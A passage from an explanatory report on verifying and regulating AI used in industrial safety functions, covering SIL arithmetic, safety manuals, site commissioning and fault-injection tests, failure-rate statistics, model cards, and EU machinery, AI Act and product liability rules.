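Until then, a company that puts AI in a safety function has to defend the choice largely on its own. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that people today would ask why anyone took the risk. Kindermann adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented an accident. This is plausible for the palletiser, because a laser scanner that scans a flat plane near the floor can miss somebody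 leaning over a low fence, and a trained camera system might detect them.

### What a certificate covers

Makers of safety equipment often pay an independent body to certify that a device is suitable for a given SIL. HSE advises that a quoted SIL should come with the conditions it depends on, such as how often the plant must test the device. It also advises that the plant still has to check the whole safety function. Suppose the palletising cell has a scanner that fails on 0.002 of demands, a safety controller that fails on 0.0005 and power switches that fail on 0.004. Each device meets SIL 2 or better, but the safety function fails if any of them fails. That happens on about 0.0065 of demands, more than the 0.005 the cell allows.

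When a product uses AI, the buyer also needs to know whether the certificate covers the processor, the software libraries, the maker's development process or the trained detector. A valid certificate for the processor is evidence that it will carry out the detector's calculations correctly, but even when those calculations are correct, the detector can still mistake a crouching technician for a sack.

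If the certificate does cover the trained detector, the integrator should check which distances, lighting, clothing and postures it applies to, and whether it includes hands as well as whole bodies. A detector certified for people standing in a bright warehouse might be a poor choice for a dusty flour mill where technicians kneel. A certificate for version 3 is also weak evidence about a retrained version 4 unless the certifier has assessed the change.

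### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power works well for a robot arm with brakes, because the arm stops and stays where it is. But a walking humanoid needs power to balance. If one that is 1.7 metres tall loses power, it can fall on anyone within about that distance, including the person whose approach triggered the stop.

The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but then the software that keeps it balanced becomes part of the safety function. If that software is a trained model, the plant has moved AI from level C to level A1, where a wrong decision can directly defeat the protection. Keeping everyone beyond falling distance avoids this problem, but it removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can work in spaces built for people.

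HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating equipment or removing power, from active protection, which has to keep operating. A chemical reactor that produces heat may need active protection, such as emergency cooling or an injection of a substance that slows the reaction. This protection depends on pumps, water and electricity, which HSE counts as part of the safety system.

The IEC requires engineers to define a safe state for each safety function and to look for safe states that become dangerous in combination. One vessel can safely release gas to a flare, which burns it off, but five vessels doing so at once may overload the flare. This matters when one model directs many units, because a bad update could push five reactors towards their pressure limits at the same time. All five safety functions can then work perfectly and still create a hazard together. Engineers who analysed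 each reactor separately, assuming the controllers would fail at different times, would have underestimated this danger.

### Advice that no light curtain can catch

A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when somebody reaches through it. It would protect a technician's hand from the moving press, but not from one of the press's accumulators, which the old isolation procedure left at 200 bar. In that case the model gave advice and a person acted on it, so no unsafe command passed through the safety controller.

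Protection against bad advice has to be built into the equipment people use when they follow the advice. The press could discharge both accumulators automatically when a technician switches it off, or a mechanical lock could cover the pipe fitting until the pressure is gone. Either would work whether the mistake came from a model, an old manual or a tired colleague.

This approach works only for hazards that somebody has foreseen. An engineer can list the ways a palletiser's arm might hit a person, because the arm has a limited reach. But a maintenance assistant can give advice on every machine in the plant, including machines that have no interlocks, so nobody can fit a safety function for each possible wrong answer. An integrator can reduce the problem by limiting the assistant, for dangerous work, to finding approved procedures and displaying them unchanged. The assistant would be less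 helpful, and it could still display the wrong procedure.

Protection around moving machinery also fails when engineers do not foresee a hazard. At the fruit packer, a SIL 3 scanner aimed at the side where people used to work would not protect somebody leaning over the fence on the other side. The SIL measures how rarely the function fails to do what engineers specified, so it does not show that they specified the right thing.

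### False trips and bypassed protection

A safety function that stops the palletiser unnecessarily is expensive and annoying. HSE advises against protective trips that reset themselves unless the plant has a good justification, so somebody usually has to walk over, check the cell and restart it. If drifting flour dust triggers the scanner ten times a shift and each restart takes three minutes, the plant loses half an hour a shift. To avoid these stops, somebody may eventually tape over a sensor or leave the bypass key turned.

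Bypassing a safety function for even a small part of the year can raise its probability of failure above the required limit. Suppose the scanner's safety function has a 0.005 probability of failure on demand when active, but staff bypass it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. The overall probability rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015, which is three times the cell's limit and too high for SIL 2. The risk would be higher still if staff used the bypass mainly while clearing jams, when they are closest to the arm.

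The model can give staff more reason to bypass the safety scanner without sending a dangerous command. For example, a new version might save time by moving the arm closer to the edge of the protected zone, which would trip the scanner more often. A vendor that looks only at picks per hour and collisions could miss this change.

IEC requires engineers to set a maximum rate of false trips before they design the safety system, and to specify how staff will clear any bypass. For the palletiser, a bypass switch could limit the arm to a very low speed and restore full protection automatically after ten minutes. The plant could also log every trip and its cause, then compare the counts before and after each update. If trips rose from two a shift to ten, the integrator would have reason to move the arm's path or return to the old version before anyone used tape to defeat the safeguard.

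## How behaviour is verified at the site

A plant can count scanner trips only once its palletiser is running. Someone has to decide whether it may run before that data exists, and most of the evidence comes from companies that have never visited the site. The vendor has tested the model, and the scanner's maker has tested the scanner. The integrator has to check whether those results hold under the site's own conditions, such as low winter sun beside a loading door.

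### Safety manuals and assumptions of use

After the Ariane 501 failure, Lions argued that suppliers should state the limits within which their devices work. In IEC 61508, the safety manual serves this purpose. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that integrators need the manual because they seldom know a device's design in detail, though they know its actual use, its surroundings and how often the plant can test it. The supplier knows the design and failure rates but has to assume how the device will be used.

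If a supplier claims that a component meets IEC 61508, the supplier must provide a safety manual for it and support the manual's claims with evidence. The standard doesn't require a certificate, and a device that has one but no manual does not comply.

For hardware, the manual lists the ways a device can fail and roughly how often. The supplier often can't tell which failures are dangerous. A valve that sticks shut does no harm in a plant that closes it in an emergency, but it could cause an explosion in one that opens it to release pressure. For software, the manual includes the program's interfaces, the computer it needs and the state it enters after a fault. Programmers can't prepare for every use, so they assume certain conditions, which the manual has to list.

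Carmakers have a similar arrangement for the "safety element out of context", such as the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues discuss. The supplier invents a plausible vehicle with its own safety requirements and designs the part to suit it. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes a passage of ISO 26262 that allows customers to use the part in different systems "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration". If an assumption doesn't fit, the integrator has to analyse the consequences.

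In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 gives little guidance on how to record and check these assumptions. They propose contracts that each pair an assumption with a guarantee. Some contracts must hold wherever the component is used, and others apply only in certain settings. They tried this on software that positions the lifting arms of two different construction machines.

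The table shows how an integrator at the drinks plant might check four assumptions from the palletiser's vendor. All the details are invented.

| Assumption of use | Check at the plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images reach the model within 0.2 seconds | Time every image for a full day | Holds |
| Light on the pallet stays between 300 and 1,000 lux | Leave a light meter in the cell for a week | Fails on sunny afternoons |
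| Packs keep their shape when lifted | Lift 50 packs of each product | Holds |
| People can reach the arm only through the gate | Walk round the fence with a measuring rod | Fails where the fence is low |

A blind on the loading door and a higher fence might be enough to correct the two failures. An assumption that nobody has written down is harder to correct. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes a 1995 account by David Garlan and colleagues, who built a system from components designed for reuse. The components conflicted, partly because several were each designed to run the program's main loop. Their developers had documented them in good faith without realising that this detail would matter.

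The same paper describes software for measuring silicon wafers in a chip factory. When its developer changed some data meant only for internal use, other teams complained because they depended on it. Even correcting an error can cause trouble if customers have compensated for it. Suppose the palletiser's model places every box 5 millimetres too far left, and an integrator shifts all the targets 5 millimetres right. When the vendor corrects the model, every box at that plant will be 5 millimetres too far right.

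A simple yes or no may not be enough when verifying a trained model, because the model works better in some conditions than in others. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts that state how likely each situation is and how safe the component is in that situation, given the evidence. The palletiser's vendor could give separate error rates for cartons and film, with the number of tests behind each rate, and the integrator could combine them with the plant's mix of products. So far the researchers have evaluated this only on single components and left combining the contracts of several components for later.

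### What model developers publish

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document on its purpose, test results and limits. Google DeepMind published two cards for robot models on 30 July 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) covers a model that turns images and instructions into movements, which is close to what a palletiser needs. On two types of robot that were new to the model, success rates rose as training time per task increased, from 24.4% to 75.6% on one and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the other. Google DeepMind also tracked collisions, but the card contains no collision figures. The company evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots. It recommends adding safety mechanisms suited to the hardware and conventional controllers to avoid collisions.

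The second card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), covers a model that interprets scenes and judges whether a robot has succeeded. Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read strictly, this might rule out using the model on a palletiser with people nearby, even if the palletiser has an excellent scanner. Under a more natural reading, the model could direct the arm as long as something else prevents injuries, but an integrator should get that confirmed in writing.

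The two cards are also hard to reconcile. The first recommends pairing the movement model with an embodied-reasoning model, the family ER 2 belongs to, for "high-level semantic safety", such as recognising a dangerous instruction. An integrator could follow both cards by using ER 2 as an extra check without counting it as a protection in the safety calculation.

| Item in a safety manual | In the two cards | What an integrator still lacks |
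|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | General purposes; no safety-critical use of ER 2 | Whether a fenced palletiser counts as safety-critical |
| Ways of failing, with rates | Success rates for On-Device 2 | Rates of dangerous movements, by type |
| Timing limits | None | The longest delay to expect |
| Conditions of use | Mainly two-armed robots standing still | Limits on light, dust, loads and camera position |
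| State after a fault | None | What the model does if an image is missing or frozen |
| Exact version | Model name and card date | A way to match the card to the installed version, and notice of changes |

Google DeepMind does not present these cards as safety manuals, and the ER 2 card refers readers to other documents for test results and known limitations. A large customer may also get more information under contract, beyond any documents the law requires developers to supply.

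Other developers may disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies. Most companies published evaluations of their main models but gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, an overlap that can make a model seem better than it is. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so plant operators who want good documentation have some choice.

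### Approving the application instead of the robot

ISO's integration standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025), now focuses on the robot application instead of just the arm and gripper, because the application also includes the goods the robot handles, its task program and the supporting machinery. ISO notes in the introduction that it can't list every significant hazard because applications vary so widely. Even applications of the same kind can carry different levels of risk, since one robot might handle a small, hot metal bolt and another a large box of paper tissues.

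ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an integrator can verify only a whole application as collaborative, not an arm by itself. An arm that stops when it touches somebody may be safe when it carries a cardboard box but not when it carries a knife. So even if the manufacturer supplies an arm with limited force, the integrator still has to show that the finished application is safe for the people around it.

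The standard has separate clauses on verifying guards and protective devices, the settings of safety functions, and the limits on contact with the human body. An annex of about 35 pages describes how to verify the design and its protective measures. No clause or annex is devoted to trained models, so an integrator has to work out which tests would show, for example, that a new version of a model still recognises sagging sacks.

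ISO 10218-2 also excludes hazards at several kinds of site, including sites with potentially explosive atmospheres. The flour mill may be one of these, because fine flour suspended in air can explode. Its integrator would then need other standards to cover the explosion risk, even if the palletiser met every requirement of ISO 10218-2.

### Commissioning the palletising cell

Suppose an integrator is installing the palletiser at the drinks plant. The integrator starts with a local hazard analysis, walking round the cell with the cleaners, the maintenance staff and somebody from the night shift. They explain that people lean over the low fence to free snagged film, and that forklift drivers collect the finished pallets. If the model stacks the packs badly, a pallet could collapse on a driver ten minutes after it leaves the cell, beyond the range of any scanner. For each hazard, the integrator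 writes down what must never happen and what evidence would show that the plant has prevented it.

Operators then test the system under the plant's own conditions. CISA advises them to start on equipment set up for testing, then move to realistic equipment outside production, and test on the live plant only when those tests have gone well. For the palletiser, this could mean running the model on recorded images, then connecting it to the real controller with a simulated arm, and finally letting it move the real arm in a locked cell.

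Three kinds of pack, four kinds of light, and a clean or dusty lens make 24 combinations. At 300 picks each, the tests need 7,200 picks, less than two days of normal production. Getting the right light will take longer, because the low afternoon sun that causes the glare comes only in winter. The integrator can imitate it in June with a floodlight, but should repeat the test in December.

The integrator then injects faults, which means causing them deliberately to see how the rest of the system responds.

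| Fault | How to cause it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image | Send the same camera image repeatedly | The controller detects the old image and stops the arm |
| Late answer | Hold back the model's output for five seconds | The controller discards it |
| Lost connection | Unplug the network cable during a lift | The arm stops and keeps hold of the pack |
| Impossible target | Send a position outside the fence | The controller rejects it |
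| Undetected person | Put a dummy wherever people can lean in, and command the arm towards it | The scanner stops the arm without the model's help |

Staff then test the model without letting it control the arm. The model receives live images and calculates where the arm should move, while the old palletising program continues to direct the arm. Software records each position the model would have chosen, and staff examine the ones that look dangerous. In 20 working days, the model makes 100,000 decisions without being able to hurt anybody. However, this trial can't show how the model responds to its own mistakes. When the model would have put a pack down crooked, the next image still shows a straight pack, because the old program placed it.

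The integrator therefore limits what the arm does in its first months of operation. The arm might run at half speed, handle only cartons, and stop whenever maintenance staff open the gate. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation. For example, the cell could go back to the old program if the model fails more than 20 times in an hour to find the next pack. The integrator relaxes one limit at a time, so that if errors increase, it is clear which change preceded the increase.

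Last, the integrator lists the events that require new tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's supplier may update it outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume the tested configuration will stay the same. A new version should trigger the full set of image tests and at least a short trial without control. A replacement camera requires the light and lens tests, and a change to the fence or the walkway requires the dummy test. At the fruit packer, this last requirement would have led somebody to put a dummy beside the new wrapping machine before staff began leaning over the fence there.

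### What a clean record proves

Some dangerous failures are too rare for commissioning tests to find. Suppose they happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

e^(−λn)

The chance of seeing no failures in n hours falls to 5% when λn is about 3, where λ is the failure rate per hour. This gives the 3/n rule, which says that after n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

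By this rule, a year without a failure shows only that the plant can expect fewer than about three failures a year. To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, a single cell would have to run for 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Two thousand plants running continuously could collect 3 million hours in about nine weeks, or 1,500 hours each. This is the best argument for pooling evidence, but it works only if the plants are alike in the ways that affect the failure rate. Suppose the model never fails dangerously at 1,900 of the plants, but does so ten times per million hours at the other 100, which stack film in low sun. The average is 0.5 failures per million hours, so there is a 22% chance that none of the 2,000 plants has a failure in the nine weeks. The vendor could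 then truthfully report an average below one failure per million hours, although the rate at 100 plants is ten times that limit.

Testing those 100 plants as a separate group would solve the problem, but each would need 30,000 hours, or more than three years. The vendor would also have to know to look for film and low sun.

Pooling data from different versions of a model causes a similar problem. If the vendor releases a new version every month, 2,000 plants can run each version for about 1.5 million hours, which is only enough to show that its rate of dangerous failures is below two in a million hours. Adding last month's hours would help only if the vendor had good reason to think the update left dangerous behaviour unchanged. If plants report only half of their dangerous failures, the vendor needs 6 million hours without a report instead of 3 million.

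IEC 61508 has a "proven in use" route that lets suppliers use operating records as evidence. According to The 61508 Association, the component must have restricted and clearly specified functions, and the records must be for a specific configuration. A general-purpose model that the developer updates every few months would have difficulty meeting either condition.

### Failures that no test has revealed

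Commissioning tests usually find failures, which the integrator corrects before continuing. This makes it easy to misuse the 3/n rule, which puts the failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. A system that gets 1% of picks wrong has about a 5% chance of making 300 good picks in a row. A tester who restarts the count after every failure therefore has an even chance of getting such a run within 14 attempts, even if the model has not improved.

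*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to decide when to stop testing. The method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure that no earlier test has shown. Biologists similarly estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet caught.

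The method works like a series of bets. Suppose an integrator bets against the claim that at least 1% of picks would reveal a new kind of failure, starting with a stake of 1. In a simplified version, each pick that reveals nothing new multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each new kind of failure multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

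The stake then has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does, the integrator can reject the claim with 95% confidence. With no new failures, this takes 302 picks, almost the same as under the 3/n rule. Unlike with the 3/n rule, the integrator can check the stake after every pick and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so a few early discoveries do not ruin it.

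Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI coding agents whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. To show that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new kind of failure, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable judgement of whether the agent had failed. When a cheaper AI judge did most of the checking, they needed 896 reliable judgements but 8,943 sessions.

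An integrator could use the method to decide when the tests have stopped revealing new kinds of failure. The integrator would still need to search for rare, severe failures, because the method counts a torn carton and a crushed hand equally. The tests must also resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Even if the chance of an item producing a new kind of failure were only one in 1,000, a plant that handles 5,000 items a day could see up to five new kinds daily.

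### Who does the testing

CISA's December 2025 guidance leaves much of the verification to owners and operators. It recommends that they test AI systems for delays and other effects on safety, keep an inventory of AI components, log inputs and outputs, and know how often to expect false alarms and missed events. It also recommends that they ask vendors what their own tests covered. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate.

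Few figures show how many plants carry out these checks, because surveys of industrial AI mostly measure whether firms use it and seldom whether they test it. American hospitals offer a rough comparison, since they too buy models from suppliers and use them under local conditions. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their patient records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that built their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to test locally.

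These figures come from hospitals' own reports and are three years old. Factories could do worse on the same questions, because a hospital can test a model on thousands of old patient records that show who became ill. Few plants have comparable records of near misses, and testing a robot arm takes up a production line.

Epic, a supplier of patient records software, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues checked the model locally in a well-known 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019.

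The researchers measured the chance that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert level would have altered the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the 0.63, which doesn't depend on that level. The study covered only one hospital, and part of the gap may come from its definition of sepsis, which differed from Epic's. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have had no warning of either problem.

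Banks have longer experience of checking models that they didn't build. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which shaped banks' practice for more than a decade. It told banks to validate the models they bought as well as their own, even when the vendor kept the workings secret. Banks were to obtain the vendor's test results, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. The guidance called for checkers with enough expertise and independence to challenge the model.

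A plant could copy most of this, but a bank has advantages that a fruit packer lacks. Large banks employ specialists to check their models, and banking supervisors examine whether the checks are done. Banks also soon learn whether many of their borrowers have repaid, whereas a plant may wait years for an accident to show that its model was unsafe.

### Central tests and local tests

Local testing takes a lot of engineering time when thousands of sites repeat the same work. If two engineers spend three weeks commissioning each palletiser, 2,000 plants will use 60,000 working days, or roughly 270 years of one engineer's time. Many small plants don't have engineers who know how to test a trained model. Engineers who do know how usually can't inspect the training data, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, they can't examine its internal calculations either.

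A developer or independent laboratory could test the model once, with far more images than any plant could collect, and share the results. This makes sense for faults that appear everywhere, such as mistaking crouching people for sacks. The tester could also compare each new version with the last before any plant installed it. But central testing couldn't show that staff at the drinks plant lean over the fence, or whether the scanner there points the right way.

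Dividing the work between central and local tests seems better than relying on only one of them. The vendor could give every integrator the same test kit, with recorded scenes, a dummy, a floodlight and software for injecting faults. If the kit took 2,000 working days to develop and cut the local work from 30 days to five per plant, the total for 2,000 plants would fall from 60,000 days to 12,000. Because every site would run the same tests, the vendor could also compare results and discover, for example, that the 100 plants with film and low sun had something in common. This would require integrators to report failed tests as well as successful ones, including failures caused by their own wiring.

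## Legal duties and liability along the supply chain

If an integrator reports that a test failed because of its own wiring, an injured worker's lawyer may later ask to see that report. The law therefore affects how openly firms share test results, as well as who must check a machine before use and who pays if it injures someone.

### Who must check a machine in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It puts the main duty on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them, keep technical documents and declare that the machine complies. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

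The manufacturer of a palletising cell is usually the integrator. A robot arm alone is partly completed machinery, so its maker has to meet only the requirements that can be met before the arm has a task. Whoever combines the arm with a gripper and a conveyor for a particular job is the manufacturer of the complete machine. A plant that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer.

Most manufacturers may carry out this assessment themselves. For some products, however, they need a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. These products include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body has to assess only the built-in system.

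| Part of the palletising cell | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| Model that directs the arm, with separate protective equipment | Not required |
| Conventional laser scanner, sold separately | Required only if its maker does not fully follow the relevant harmonised standards |
| Trained detector that stops the arm and keeps learning on site | Required |
| Trained detector that stops the arm but finished learning before sale | Unclear |

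The last row could matter most in practice, because most trained models stop learning before anyone installs them. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in use, and the regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" and "intended evolution" support it. A broad reading covers any trained safety component. It also has some support, because one reason for requiring outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and that uncertainty is much the same for a detector that has stopped learning. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before relying on the narrow reading.

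Even where outside assessment is compulsory, no outside assessor has to inspect the installed cell. A notified body could approve a trained detector that the integrator then points at the wrong side of the cell.

The regulation also requires machines to be able to show which safety-related software they are running and collect evidence of any modification. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a record of new safety software versions for five years. The control system of a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and space. Regulators can demand the records to check compliance, but this rule doesn't give an injured worker the right to see them.

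A plant can become a machine's manufacturer by making a substantial modification to it. A change is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the plant must therefore either add protective equipment that requires altering the safety control system or take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. At the fruit packer, the new wrapping machine drew staff to the unmonitored side of the cell. If protecting them requires a second scanner connected to the safety controller, the plant has probably made a substantial modification and must assess the affected machinery again.

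### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Under the Act as first written, an AI safety component in a machine could have had to meet both these requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where almost none of the Act's high-risk provisions apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that lawmakers authorise the Commission to write. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management,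 record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Industry argued for the change on the grounds that nobody should have to assess the same machine twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its manufacturer might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the machine containing it. A single assessment could also be safer, since an assessor who sees the detector and the machine together is more likely to notice if they are incompatible. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, 2026).

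Critics see a gap in protection from January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, which could be more than 18 months, because machinery will have no equivalent of the AI Act's full requirements during that time. The same amending law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, to 2 August 2028, so machinery's move to the Machinery Regulation is not the main reason for the gap. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* criticises the wider delay as a retreat from the EU's earlier approach to digital regulation, but accepts that the move solves the problem of double regulation.

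The move does leave two other gaps. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's requirements will not apply instead, because lawmakers have already disapplied them for machinery. The list of AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect also omits Articles 25 and 26, which cover cooperation between suppliers and the duties of operators. EUROGIP concludes that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

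Older law fills part of the second gap. Under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment, if a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, the employer must have it inspected after installation and before first use. This comes close to requiring a local test. But lawmakers wrote the directive before trained models were common in machinery, and an inspector could comply by checking the fence and the emergency stop without checking how the model performs with film.

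Under the definition of high risk, an AI safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning, a detector that finished learning before sale might therefore not need to meet the new AI requirements or be assessed by a notified body. The same might be true of the model that directs the arm. The amended AI Act treats a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which could include that model, but the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for systems that perform a safety function.

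### Where the AI Act still applies directly

The AI Act's high-risk list still covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and its requirements for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. For example, an integrator might take a general-purpose assistant that answers maintenance questions at a waterworks and connect it to the chlorine pumps so that it can shut them off when the dose is too high.

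The Act puts most duties on the "provider", normally the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Under *Article 25*, in the amended text on the European Commission's help site, another firm can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The integrator at the waterworks did the last of these. If the waterworks' own staff had made the connection, the waterworks would be the provider.

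The original provider must then help the new one. Since July 2026 this has explicitly included supplying technical documents, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is roughly what an integrator needs for a safety case. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and cautious lawyers will probably add it.

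A separate rule, which is harder to avoid, requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model for it to have a written agreement on the information, access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large firms. A developer can still avoid these duties by refusing to supply its model for high-risk use. An integrator that uses the model for that purpose anyway will be the provider, but will lack the information it needs to comply.

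The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee it, and make sure that any input data they control suits its purpose. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers about it before using it. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator.

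Article 26 does not expressly require operators to test the system on site before using it. A waterworks could meet most of the article's duties by training its staff and reading the logs, without simulating a stuck chlorine sensor. The operator would have to run such a test if the provider's instructions required it, which makes the quality of those instructions important.

Developers of general-purpose models have duties even if no one uses their models for high-risk work. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, its size and the kinds of data used to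 train it. The list does not include error rates, response times or advance notice of updates. A developer could provide everything on it and still not give the integrator most of what a functional safety manual contains.

An integrator who receives too little information can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. But some robot models may fall outside these rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used a large amount of computing and it can generate language, images or video. A model that outputs only arm movements might not qualify, although the language model that plans the robot's work probably would.

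Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Real chains often don't divide so clearly, as CERRE observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). The palletiser's vendor, for example, fine-tunes a model, sells a finished product and sends updates to plants it has never visited.

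### The new EU rules on who pays

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. By July 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

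Software now counts as a product, whether it runs in the machine or on a remote server. A digital service that a machine needs in order to work counts as a component, so a hosted model could be one. The manufacturer of the finished machine is liable for a defective component that it included or allowed, and the component's maker is liable too. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

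A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions from that product's manufacturer. A model developer could use this defence if the vendor connected the model to a camera that was too slow. The defence would be weaker if the model mistook people for sacks in good images.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably appeared after the product went on sale, such as one caused by wear or damage. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes being able to send updates or agreeing to let another firm send them, so an integrator who allows the vendor to update the palletiser remains responsible for the result. The directive's preamble makes an exception where the owner fails to install a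 safety update the manufacturer supplied.

Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. This rule is sensible because vendors might otherwise hesitate to publish improvements that lawyers could treat as an admission that the old version was defective.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an update or modification can also bring an older product under the new rules, and DataGuidance adds that continuous learning by an AI system can count as a substantial modification. For machinery, however, the directive uses the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A palletiser sold in 2025 may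 therefore stay under the old rules after a routine model update. An injured worker's lawyer could reply that the new model is itself a product and that the vendor put it on the market in 2027, and courts have not yet settled the question.

Time limits could also leave some workers unprotected. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the injured person has already started a case. If a palletiser stays in service for fifteen years, its last five fall outside this period, although a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

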